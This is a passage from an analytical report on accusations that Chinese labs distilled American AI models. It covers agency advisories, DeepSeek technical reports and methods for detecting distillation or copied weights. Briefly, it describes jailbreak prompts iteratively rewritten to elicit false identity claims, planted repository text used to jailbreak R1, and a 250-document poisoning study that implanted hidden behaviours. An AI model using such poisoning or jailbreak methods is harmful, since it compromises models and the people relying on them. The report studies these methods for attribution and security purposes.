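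The agencies' broadest conclusion was that distillation is "the critical core" of the companies' model development, which they inferred from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication. This doesn't follow, because a lab may collect text on that scale for one part of post-training and still depend mostly on its own pre-training and reinforcement learning. The agencies did not compare distillation with the rest of the labs' work. They also published no evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

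### The dates in the DeepSeek list

The advisory's paragraph on DeepSeek has a dating error that anyone can check. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. It later updated both models, and the right-hand column allows for those updates.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Next DeepSeek V3 or R1 release |
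|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" (GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini) | July 2024 or April 2025 | V3, December 2024, or R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3 update, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
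| "GPT-4 Nano" (presumably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

At least nine of the twelve came out after the original R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train it. The later R1 update of May 2025 could have drawn on Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, but is very unlikely to have drawn on Claude Sonnet 4, which was six days old. Goldman (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, noted that V3.1 appeared just two weeks after GPT-5, so DeepSeek could have added GPT-5's answers only at the very end of training. An experimental version of V3.2 came out on the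 same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the finished V3.2, released in December, was the first V3 model that could have used all twelve.

So if "V3 models" includes V3.2, the list of teachers is possible, but the stated period is still wrong. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August, which is late for "mid-2025", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, which is too late. Most likely the agencies gathered everything they had on DeepSeek up to late 2025 and gave the wrong end date. They should also have separated the models DeepSeek could have used for R1 from those it could have used only for V3, since no version of R1 came out after May 2025.

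The advisory contains similar slips elsewhere. The agencies wrote that MiniMax distilled Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so they must mean a later version of M2. Their list for Moonshot includes the same Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana, Google's nickname for it. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs hardly counts as extracting a restricted capability.

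These mistakes look like the work of people who copied model names out of raw material without checking them. They don't show that the campaigns never happened, but they make the advisory a poor guide to which American model helped which Chinese one. This matters most for the original R1 and V3, the models the argument began with. The agencies called DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about R1. But the $5.6 million figure comes from the V3 technical report of December 2024. Of the models on the agencies' list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini existed then, and the agencies gave no estimate of how much data DeepSeek took from them.

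### DeepSeek's small share

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February count, and MiniMax for nearly 80 per cent. Anyone who had read only the news coverage since R1 would have expected the reverse. DeepSeek also comes first in the advisory and is the main subject of OpenAI's memo.

Anthropic can only count use of Claude. DeepSeek may have taken far more from OpenAI, whose models were the obvious ones to distill in 2024, and a lab that wants examples of good reasoning may not need many. Both explanations are reasonable, but OpenAI has not published a count that would confirm the first. DeepSeek's prominence is probably also partly due to the shock of R1, which made it the Chinese lab that American politicians knew about.

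The July 2026 figure changes the assessment of DeepSeek's recent models. At an average of more than 860,000 exchanges a day, DeepSeek would have passed its whole February total in a little over four hours. But those exchanges came a year and a half after R1, so they cannot have helped to produce it. The public evidence that DeepSeek distils American models is now much stronger than the evidence that distillation explains its breakthrough of January 2025.

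### Replies from China

The Chinese government answered the advisory within a day. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the accusation "groundless in fact and without basis in law", described distillation as a neutral method in use everywhere, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect particular companies. The ministry's statement also called the geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements unfair. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reproduces the statement almost in full. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the government then threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies over distillation.

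This denial is weaker than it sounds, because the ministry defended distillation at length but did not say that the six companies had refrained from it or that Anthropic had misidentified the accounts. Its complaint about geographic restrictions also suggests that at least one Chinese lab was trying to get around them. According to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also said that the charge lacked evidence. This objection is stronger, because the agencies published their conclusions without the supporting material.

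The ministry also countered that US companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It named no companies, but the claim is true of at least Nvidia, which has openly trained models in its Nemotron series on text from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. This is a reply to anyone who thinks distillation is shameful in itself, but not to the complaint about false accounts, because DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly permits distillation, and Nvidia had no need to deceive anyone to get its outputs.

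The companies have said almost nothing. None of the three labs that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the charge. Alibaba had not answered even the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to Bloomberg's *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). A company facing sanctions has good reasons to keep quiet whether or not it is guilty, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

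Tian Feng defended Chen and Zhang, calling the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months after his comments.

### The accusers' interests

Anthropic has a stake in the allegations too. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow Chinese AI, and in its February disclosure Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. Without distillation as an explanation, good Chinese models would look like evidence that export controls don't work. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, whose open-weight models are much cheaper. Fortune (2026) set the accusation beside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright claim over books it had used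 without permission, which weakens its moral complaint but doesn't affect whether its logs are accurate.

Anthropic also has some reason to play distillation down. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, linked the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public and to the question of whether a frontier lab can defend its lead. Investors will not like reading that a rival can copy Claude's abilities by opening accounts. Anthropic would take a serious legal risk if it made up figures in a letter to senators. It seems more likely that Anthropic counted generously and overstated what the traffic proves than that it invented the campaigns.

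Some American companies have urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published their letter in July, and Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it, Caixin Global reports. These companies have their own reasons, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models and Meta used distillation to make its open-weight model Muse Glimmer.

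A lawsuit would force Anthropic to produce its logs and Alibaba to disclose what it trained Qwen on. But a Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over civil suits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

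## Documents: what Chinese papers and company reports disclose

Most of the accused companies have kept quiet about the accusations, but they publish a great deal about how they train their models. Chinese universities and smaller firms publish too, and some of their papers name the American model that generated their training data.

### Reuters' review of 300 documents

On 17 November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. The review, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes how distillation of American models has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies have written software to automate distillation, and specialist workers prepare the material for training smaller Chinese models.

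In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that too much reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, to help train a smaller model to write such plans.

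A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to teams short of chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and then train on it as often as they like.

Reuters does not explain how it chose the documents, so the review can't show how common the practice is. It also reveals little about flagship models. The students in these examples are mostly small or specialised, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper appeared, so it is an unlikely teacher for anyone trying to catch up with the latest Claude. The Alibaba paper comes closest, because in it researchers at one of the six accused companies report training Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs. But a lab that broke a provider's terms to train its best model is unlikely to publish a paper about it, so reviews of this kind probably miss the cases that matter most.

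The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but none instructs companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. They would have had little reason to ask if nothing they did came near that boundary.

An earlier Reuters review covered more than 80 papers and patents, many of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. According to C4ISRNET's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), members of a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University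 of China used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, to write training data for a program that classifies social media posts. A code summariser and a text classifier have little to do with how good Kimi or Qwen is, though they may worry the Pentagon.

### DeepSeek's account of V3

The developers' own technical reports are a better guide to the flagship models, and DeepSeek's are unusually detailed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters (weights), most of them divided among small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The model therefore uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, which saves a lot of computing.

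The difficulty with this design is that some experts become popular and the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert i an adjustable bias b, and let the router choose the eight experts with the largest values of

$$s_i + b_i$$

where s is the ordinary score. After each training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek tested the idea by training two models of about 229 billion parameters on the same data, one with the usual penalty and one with the biases. The second scored 74.5 instead of 70.7 on a set of school maths problems, and 46.3 instead of 40.2 on a coding test.

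V3 also stores many of its intermediate results in 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek wrote its own scheduling software so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. A lab can't learn any of this by collecting ChatGPT's answers, because they don't show how OpenAI spreads work across its chips. It could in principle learn it from a spy, but DeepSeek's researchers published the balancing method with experiments, and American labs disclose so little about their training that outsiders can't tell whether one of them had the method earlier.

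DeepSeek used 1.5 million examples for V3's supervised fine-tuning. It reports that an internal model of the R1 series wrote the reasoning examples. Its older chatbot V2.5 wrote the others, such as creative writing and simple questions, and human annotators checked V2.5's examples. When DeepSeek trained V2.5 on reasoning examples of this kind, its score on a set of competition maths problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2, so if OpenAI's outputs had gone into the internal R1 model, V3 would have benefited too. DeepSeek's account also doesn't cover what V2.5 had learned from.

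Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a separate statement by DeepSeek about pre-training. The company said it had trained V3's base model, the version before post-training, only on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It admitted that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It also said it had not intentionally included OpenAI's synthetic data in the cooldown, the last part of pre-training, for which developers usually save their best material.

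### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's training cost became famous in January 2025, when investors took it as a sign that frontier AI needed far fewer chips than they had thought. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
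| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The calculation also omits salaries and data, and probably the internal R1 model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek later put the cost of turning the V3 base model into R1 at $294,000. At $2 per GPU hour, that is 147,000 hours, almost 30 times the 5,000 hours listed for all of V3's post-training, so those 5,000 hours can't include the internal model unless it took far less computing than the released one. The $5.6 million is therefore not comparable to an American company's whole budget for developing a model.

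The NSA, CISA and FBI objected that the figure omits the cost of distilled data, but API fees would barely have changed it. Suppose DeepSeek had bought all 1.5 million fine-tuning examples from OpenAI, at a generous 5,000 tokens each. They would have cost $75,000 at GPT-4o's late-2024 price of $10 per million output tokens, or $450,000 at o1's price of $60, which is less than a tenth of the total. The objection is stronger if the agencies meant that DeepSeek avoided the cost of building a teacher model, but then they would need to show that it relied on one.

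### The R1 recipe and the answer to Nature's referees

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes first training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from V3's base model. For each question, R1-Zero makes 16 attempts. The training program gives each attempt i a reward r, mostly for a correct final answer, and compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

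If four of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct ones more likely. With this method, called group relative policy optimisation, DeepSeek doesn't have to train a second large model to estimate how well each attempt is going.

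This stage has no obvious role for an American teacher model. R1-Zero generates its own attempts at the problems, more than five million over the run, and simple programs check the answers against a reference solution or a set of tests. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 with several more stages, where outside text could more easily have entered the training data. The first stage used a few thousand "cold-start" examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek took correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of them in a more natural style, and used those rewrites to prompt "an LLM" to rewrite more. DeepSeek doesn't name that model, but it says V3 did the final polishing, and V3 probably did this rewriting too. A later fine-tuning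 stage used roughly 800,000 examples.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in peer-reviewed form in Nature that September, and the journal released the researchers' exchange with the referees. In it, the DeepSeek researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but repeated that its base model had been exposed to AI-written text on the web. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but that other labs' attempts to replicate it suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them.

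The denial covers only reasoning examples and OpenAI. It doesn't cover Claude, or the use of an outside model to grade answers or write ordinary chat examples. DeepSeek's other statements fill some of these gaps, and together they describe a process with no deliberate use of American models' outputs. But DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so readers can't check this.

Tunstall's argument doesn't require the same trust, because others can test a published recipe. Anyone with enough chips can run reinforcement learning on a decent base model and see whether it starts to reason. Other labs have done this successfully, so R1's method works, and DeepSeek would not have needed OpenAI's reasoning examples even if it used some. The replications can't show that DeepSeek used none. They also start from recent base models, which have usually been trained on plenty of chatbot text from the web,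 so they don't show how well the recipe would work on a model trained without any.

### Newer reports from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. Much of the new engineering is for handling very long texts. V4 compresses its stored record of the text it has already processed, so at a million tokens it needs 27 per cent of the computing per token that V3.2 needed, and 10 per cent of the memory for that record.

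V4's post-training relies heavily on distillation, but of DeepSeek's own models. The company trained more than ten specialists, in fields such as mathematics and coding, and merged them into one student by minimising

$$L = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

Here π_θ is the student's probabilities for the next token, π_E is those of specialist i, and w is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. D_KL measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The student writes the text itself and learns to match a specialist's full list of probabilities at every token. Claude and GPT don't give API customers this full list, so DeepSeek could not use either as a teacher at this stage.

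Outputs from American models could still have helped to train the specialists. DeepSeek says each specialist began with supervised fine-tuning on "high-quality, domain-specific data", but in its passage on specialist training it doesn't identify who or what wrote that data. It gave more detail about V3. DeepSeek also reports that V4 uses written criteria to grade its own attempts at tasks with no checkable answer. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek had asked Claude to do such grading. Both accounts may be true, because a lab could use Claude's grades to train or check its own grader.

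Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 is best known for MuonClip, a training method that stops certain values inside the model from growing out of control. Moonshot used it to train K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any of the sudden jumps in error that can force a lab to restart from an earlier point. To teach K2 to use software, the company collected over 3,000 real tools, generated more than 20,000 artificial ones and used models to simulate tasks with them. Moonshot says it used K1.5 and other in-house models to generate candidate answers for fine-tuning, but it doesn't name the models it used to evaluate those answers.

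In its May 2025 report on Qwen3, Alibaba similarly credits its own models. Earlier Qwen models extracted text from documents and wrote synthetic mathematics and code for a pre-training set of 36 trillion tokens. One stage of reinforcement learning used only 3,995 problems, yet raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects, and the Alibaba paper in which GPT-4 wrote multilingual training material had appeared a month before the report. Reuters does not claim that this material went into Qwen3. But the Qwen3 report does not disclose that Alibaba's researchers were making such data, which is a good reason not to treat a flagship report as a complete list of sources.

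Z.AI's GLM-4.5 report of August 2025 describes a method similar to V4's, in which the company trained specialist models and merged them by self-distillation. For GLM-5, released in February 2026, Z.AI adopted DeepSeek's published sparse attention, which lets a model skip most of a long text at each step.

The 2025 reports can't confirm or refute Anthropic's largest counts, which cover traffic from the spring and summer of 2026. For a recent model, a lab sometimes offers only a brief denial. C4ISRNET reports that in July 2026 Moonshot rejected the Trump administration's allegation that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation, and credited the model to its proprietary innovations. A lab can easily use both distillation and its own innovations, as the K2 report shows how much original engineering goes into a model before anyone adds fine-tuning data.

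### Recipes and outputs that travel openly

Chinese labs also get American methods by reading about them. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm is a simpler version of one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. For V3, DeepSeek used constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique that uses a model's own judgements as feedback. *DeepSeek-V4* credits OpenAI for a way of capping extreme values that made training more stable. None of this required theft, although American labs now keep many of their best methods secret.

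Some methods used in Chinese models draw on both American and Chinese research. Keller Jordan and other researchers in the United States introduced Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights, in 2024. Moonshot scaled it up and modified it for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek then used it for V4, citing both groups. V4 also uses on-policy distillation. Alibaba had used a version of this method for the smaller Qwen3 models, and the American company Thinking Machines built on Alibaba's results in an article that DeepSeek cites.

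R1 had the widest influence. Sun told Scientific American that R1 may have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models during 2025, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats its training process as the standard reference for reasoning models. The guide also calls R1 "fully open-source", which overstates its openness because the training data remain private.

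American companies use outputs from Chinese models as well as Chinese methods. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning of its Inkling model. The outputs presumably served much the same purpose as R1's cold-start examples, giving the model a usable way of answering before later stages improved it. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines, like Nvidia with R1, didn't need false accounts to get the outputs.

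Borrowing of this kind makes the origin of training data harder to trace. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, a month before Anthropic accused the company of distilling Claude. If K2.5 was trained on some of Claude's answers, Inkling may have learned a little from Claude through K2.5.

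## Tests on released models: can copying be detected?

Researchers can also look for signs of copying in the released models. Some look for evidence of distillation by studying a model's answers for habits it may have picked up from a teacher model. Others look for copied weights by comparing the model's weights with another model's.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

Soon after DeepSeek released V3, users noticed that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood told the House committee that this happened because DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models on such a large scale.

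Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested eight models systematically for this kind of slip in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They asked questions such as "Which team or company developed you?" Models usually answer a plain question the way their developer trained them to, so the researchers wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts. A program rewrote these prompts over many rounds and kept the ones that produced false answers. GPT-4o mini judged the answers against a list of facts about each model. The strict score is the share of attempts in which a model claimed to be another developer's. The researchers checked samples of these cases by hand and agreed with the judge at least 96 per cent of the time.

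Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek V3 gave the most suspicious answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave almost none. V3's strict score was 25 per cent overall but 7 per cent on prompts without identity-related keywords, so the prompts may have suggested many of its false answers.

The test can also miss distillation. Microsoft openly used GPT outputs to train Phi-4, yet Phi-4 did not get the highest score. It mostly answered that Microsoft had made it, alone or with OpenAI, and Lee and colleagues suspect that Microsoft had curated the relevant training data. Their comparison of models before and after post-training shows how well this can work:

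| Model | Strict score before post-training | Strict score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Alibaba) | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B (Meta) | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1-70B (Meta) | 28.8% | 8.2% |

### Chatbot text on the web

Lee and colleagues took the high scores before post-training as a sign of more distillation. But Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, an American model, has the highest score in the table, above V3's. Nobody in this dispute has alleged that Meta also harvested ChatGPT's answers. If it didn't, a model must be able to learn to call itself ChatGPT in some other way.

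The most obvious way for a model to pick up ChatGPT's name is from the web. Since late 2022 people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, and developers collect them along with other web text. A model that has not yet learned its own name tends to give the name that most often follows "I am an AI model called" in its training data. DeepSeek has said that this kind of text got into V3's pre-training data. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge the problem and say that cleaning the data thoroughly would cost too much to be practical.

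In his own testimony, Mahmood describes a researcher who planted manipulated text in public code repositories. DeepSeek later collected the text while training R1, and the researcher could then use it to get past R1's safeguards. Mahmood also cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 13 billion parameters. If so little text can change a model's behaviour, V3 calling itself ChatGPT is very weak evidence of the scale of any distillation.

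The best evidence for distillation in the identity test is Qwen-Max's references to Claude, which appeared in 32 per cent of its strict cases. The open Qwen2.5 models mostly referred to GPT. Qwen-Max would first refuse to play a role and then identify itself as Claude, in wording very similar to Claude's own reply to such an attack. The tested version dates from September 2024, when the web had far more ChatGPT text than Claude text, so ordinary web pages are a less convincing explanation here. They are still a possible one, because people had been posting Claude's answers for over a year.

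Telling the two explanations apart would require finding a trait in the student that came from the teacher but not from the public web. A provider can create such a trait by marking its model's answers. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the provider makes the teacher choose green tokens slightly more often. A student trained on enough of this text picks up the preference. Of 10,000 tokens from an unrelated model, about 5,000 should be green, with a standard deviation of roughly 50. A count of 5,250 would be five standard deviations too high, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

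*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) develops this idea further by testing marks designed to show up in student models, with a mathematical upper bound on the rate of false alarms. But if a provider marks all its answers, customers will post some of them and the mark will slowly spread through the web. The provider would do better to use a separate key to mark answers to accounts it already suspects. If that mark turned up in Qwen or Kimi, it would be very hard to attribute to web text, although the lab might have bought the answers from a reseller.

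*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for detecting distillation often depend on marks planted in advance. The provider has to add these marks before the answers leave its servers, so such methods can't settle the argument about V3 and R1 unless OpenAI was already marking its answers in 2024.

A student's resemblance to a teacher released only a few weeks earlier would also help show copying, because the web would contain little of that teacher's text. Traces of a chain of thought that the provider has never shown to customers would help too, although an outsider would have trouble recognising them.

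### Similar answers and similar grammar

Lee and colleagues also measured how closely models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, a test that doesn't depend on what a model calls itself. They gave GPT-4o and the tested models the same questions, covering general reasoning, mathematics and everyday requests, and had a judge model rate the similarity of the answers in style, logic and content from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17, Qwen2.5-72B 4.14 and DeepSeek V3 4.10, while Claude scored 3.74, Doubao 3.72 and Llama 3.63. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, only slightly higher than the top Chinese models.

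As a control, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on the evaluation data for three rounds. Its similarity score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after the first round to 4.22 after the third. This shows that the score responds to distillation, but the model had already seen the questions and could have memorised some answers.

Another experiment in the paper gives a reason to distrust the ranking. DeepSeek had openly distilled R1 into six smaller models, which scored between 3.24 and 3.78 for similarity to R1 on maths problems. On the same kind of problems, Google's Gemini 2.0 reasoning model scored 4.43 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, and R1 scored 4.68. If the score measured distillation, Google would have copied OpenAI more closely than the six distilled models copied R1. The scores probably differ because strong models solve maths problems in similar ways, while small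 ones make different mistakes.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, avoid much of this problem by looking at grammar instead of content. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five, such as determiner, adjective, noun. It builds a profile of these patterns for each possible teacher T, then calculates

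$$Z(S,T) = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)\right]}{\sigma(T)}$$

δ is the distance between the suspect S's answer to prompt i and T's profile, μ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers to that prompt from the same profile, and σ is the spread of those distances. A low Z therefore means the suspect writes more like T than unrelated models do. If no candidate stands out clearly enough, SCOUT selects none.

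Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other developers had built by further training two known students of R1. It identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, on both mathematics and conversation, so later reinforcement learning had not removed the traces of R1. In a separate experiment on small students fresh from distillation, it identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT never wrongly named another model in either group. With only 19 cases per group, however, the true rate of false identifications could still be as high as about 15 per cent.

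This is much better evidence than what a model calls itself, but AI-generated text on the web can still confuse the test. SCOUT correctly found no trace of R1 in the two Qwen models from which DeepSeek had made the students. But Alibaba released those models in 2024, before R1 existed, so they could not have been trained on R1's output from the web. The comparison therefore shows only that SCOUT can distinguish a student from a model that was never trained on the teacher's text. A recent Chinese model has been trained on plenty of GPT and Claude text, whether or not its developer queried either one.

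SCOUT is also much less likely to identify the exact teacher when the candidates include several versions of one model, or models that learned from each other. It would therefore be little help in checking the security agencies' list of twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled. Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can hide an earlier teacher, and they warn that failing to detect distillation doesn't prove there was none.

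### Why copied weights stay recognisable

A model's architecture and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, are the easiest parts to compare, but they prove little because Chinese labs openly adopt one another's published designs and a thief can replace the tokenizer. The parameters are much more informative.

A model's weights start as random numbers, and this random start affects which unit takes on which function. Suppose unit 17 in one layer comes to respond to French text. In another model with a different random start, some other unit will have that function, even if both developers use the same data, because nothing in training ties functions to particular positions. Further training adjusts unit 17 but is unlikely to move its function to unit 400. A copied model therefore still matches its parent position by position after further training.

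*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this to test whether two models had separate random starts. The researchers measure how closely the models' weights match, then shuffle the units of one model and measure again. Shuffling units together with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged, so if the two models really are independent, the original order should match no better than the shuffled ones. If k of n shuffled copies match at least as well as the original, then

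$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

If the original beats all 99 shuffled copies, p is 0.01, meaning independent models would produce such a result at most once in a hundred tests. The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked when one model had been heavily fine-tuned.

These p-values are valid whatever text the models were trained on. A Chinese model trained from its own random initial weights on millions of Claude's answers would still count as independent of Claude, so the test can distinguish copied weights from distillation.

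A thief who knows about the test could deliberately shuffle the units, so the researchers also propose a version that first matches units by how they respond to text. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that very long further training, or cutting whole units out of a model, can also change weight fingerprints substantially. A thief might escape detection this way, but extra retraining would reduce the money saved by stealing the model.

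### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The best-known accusation of copying based on model weights involves two Chinese companies. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which it said it had trained from scratch. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", or turning an ordinary model into one with many experts and training it further.

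The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the numbers vary in four kinds of matrix in each layer. It then checked whether this spread rises and falls from layer to layer in the same way in both models. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper also tested the method on models with a known parent, including one that Alibaba had itself upcycled, and their patterns remained similar to the parent's.

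Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the charge on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Zhang (2025) reported that the accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei said the code for some basic components drew on open-source work, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. This is plausible, and borrowed code does not imply borrowed weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

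The correlation is suspicious but doesn't prove copying. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the method reduces more than 14 billion parameters to four lists of 48 numbers. Two unrelated models could have similar lists because the spread of their weights changes similarly with depth. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the measure as part of a study of more than 110 pairs of models. The measure gave high scores to models with a common base, but its scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series, so a high score can have causes other than copying.

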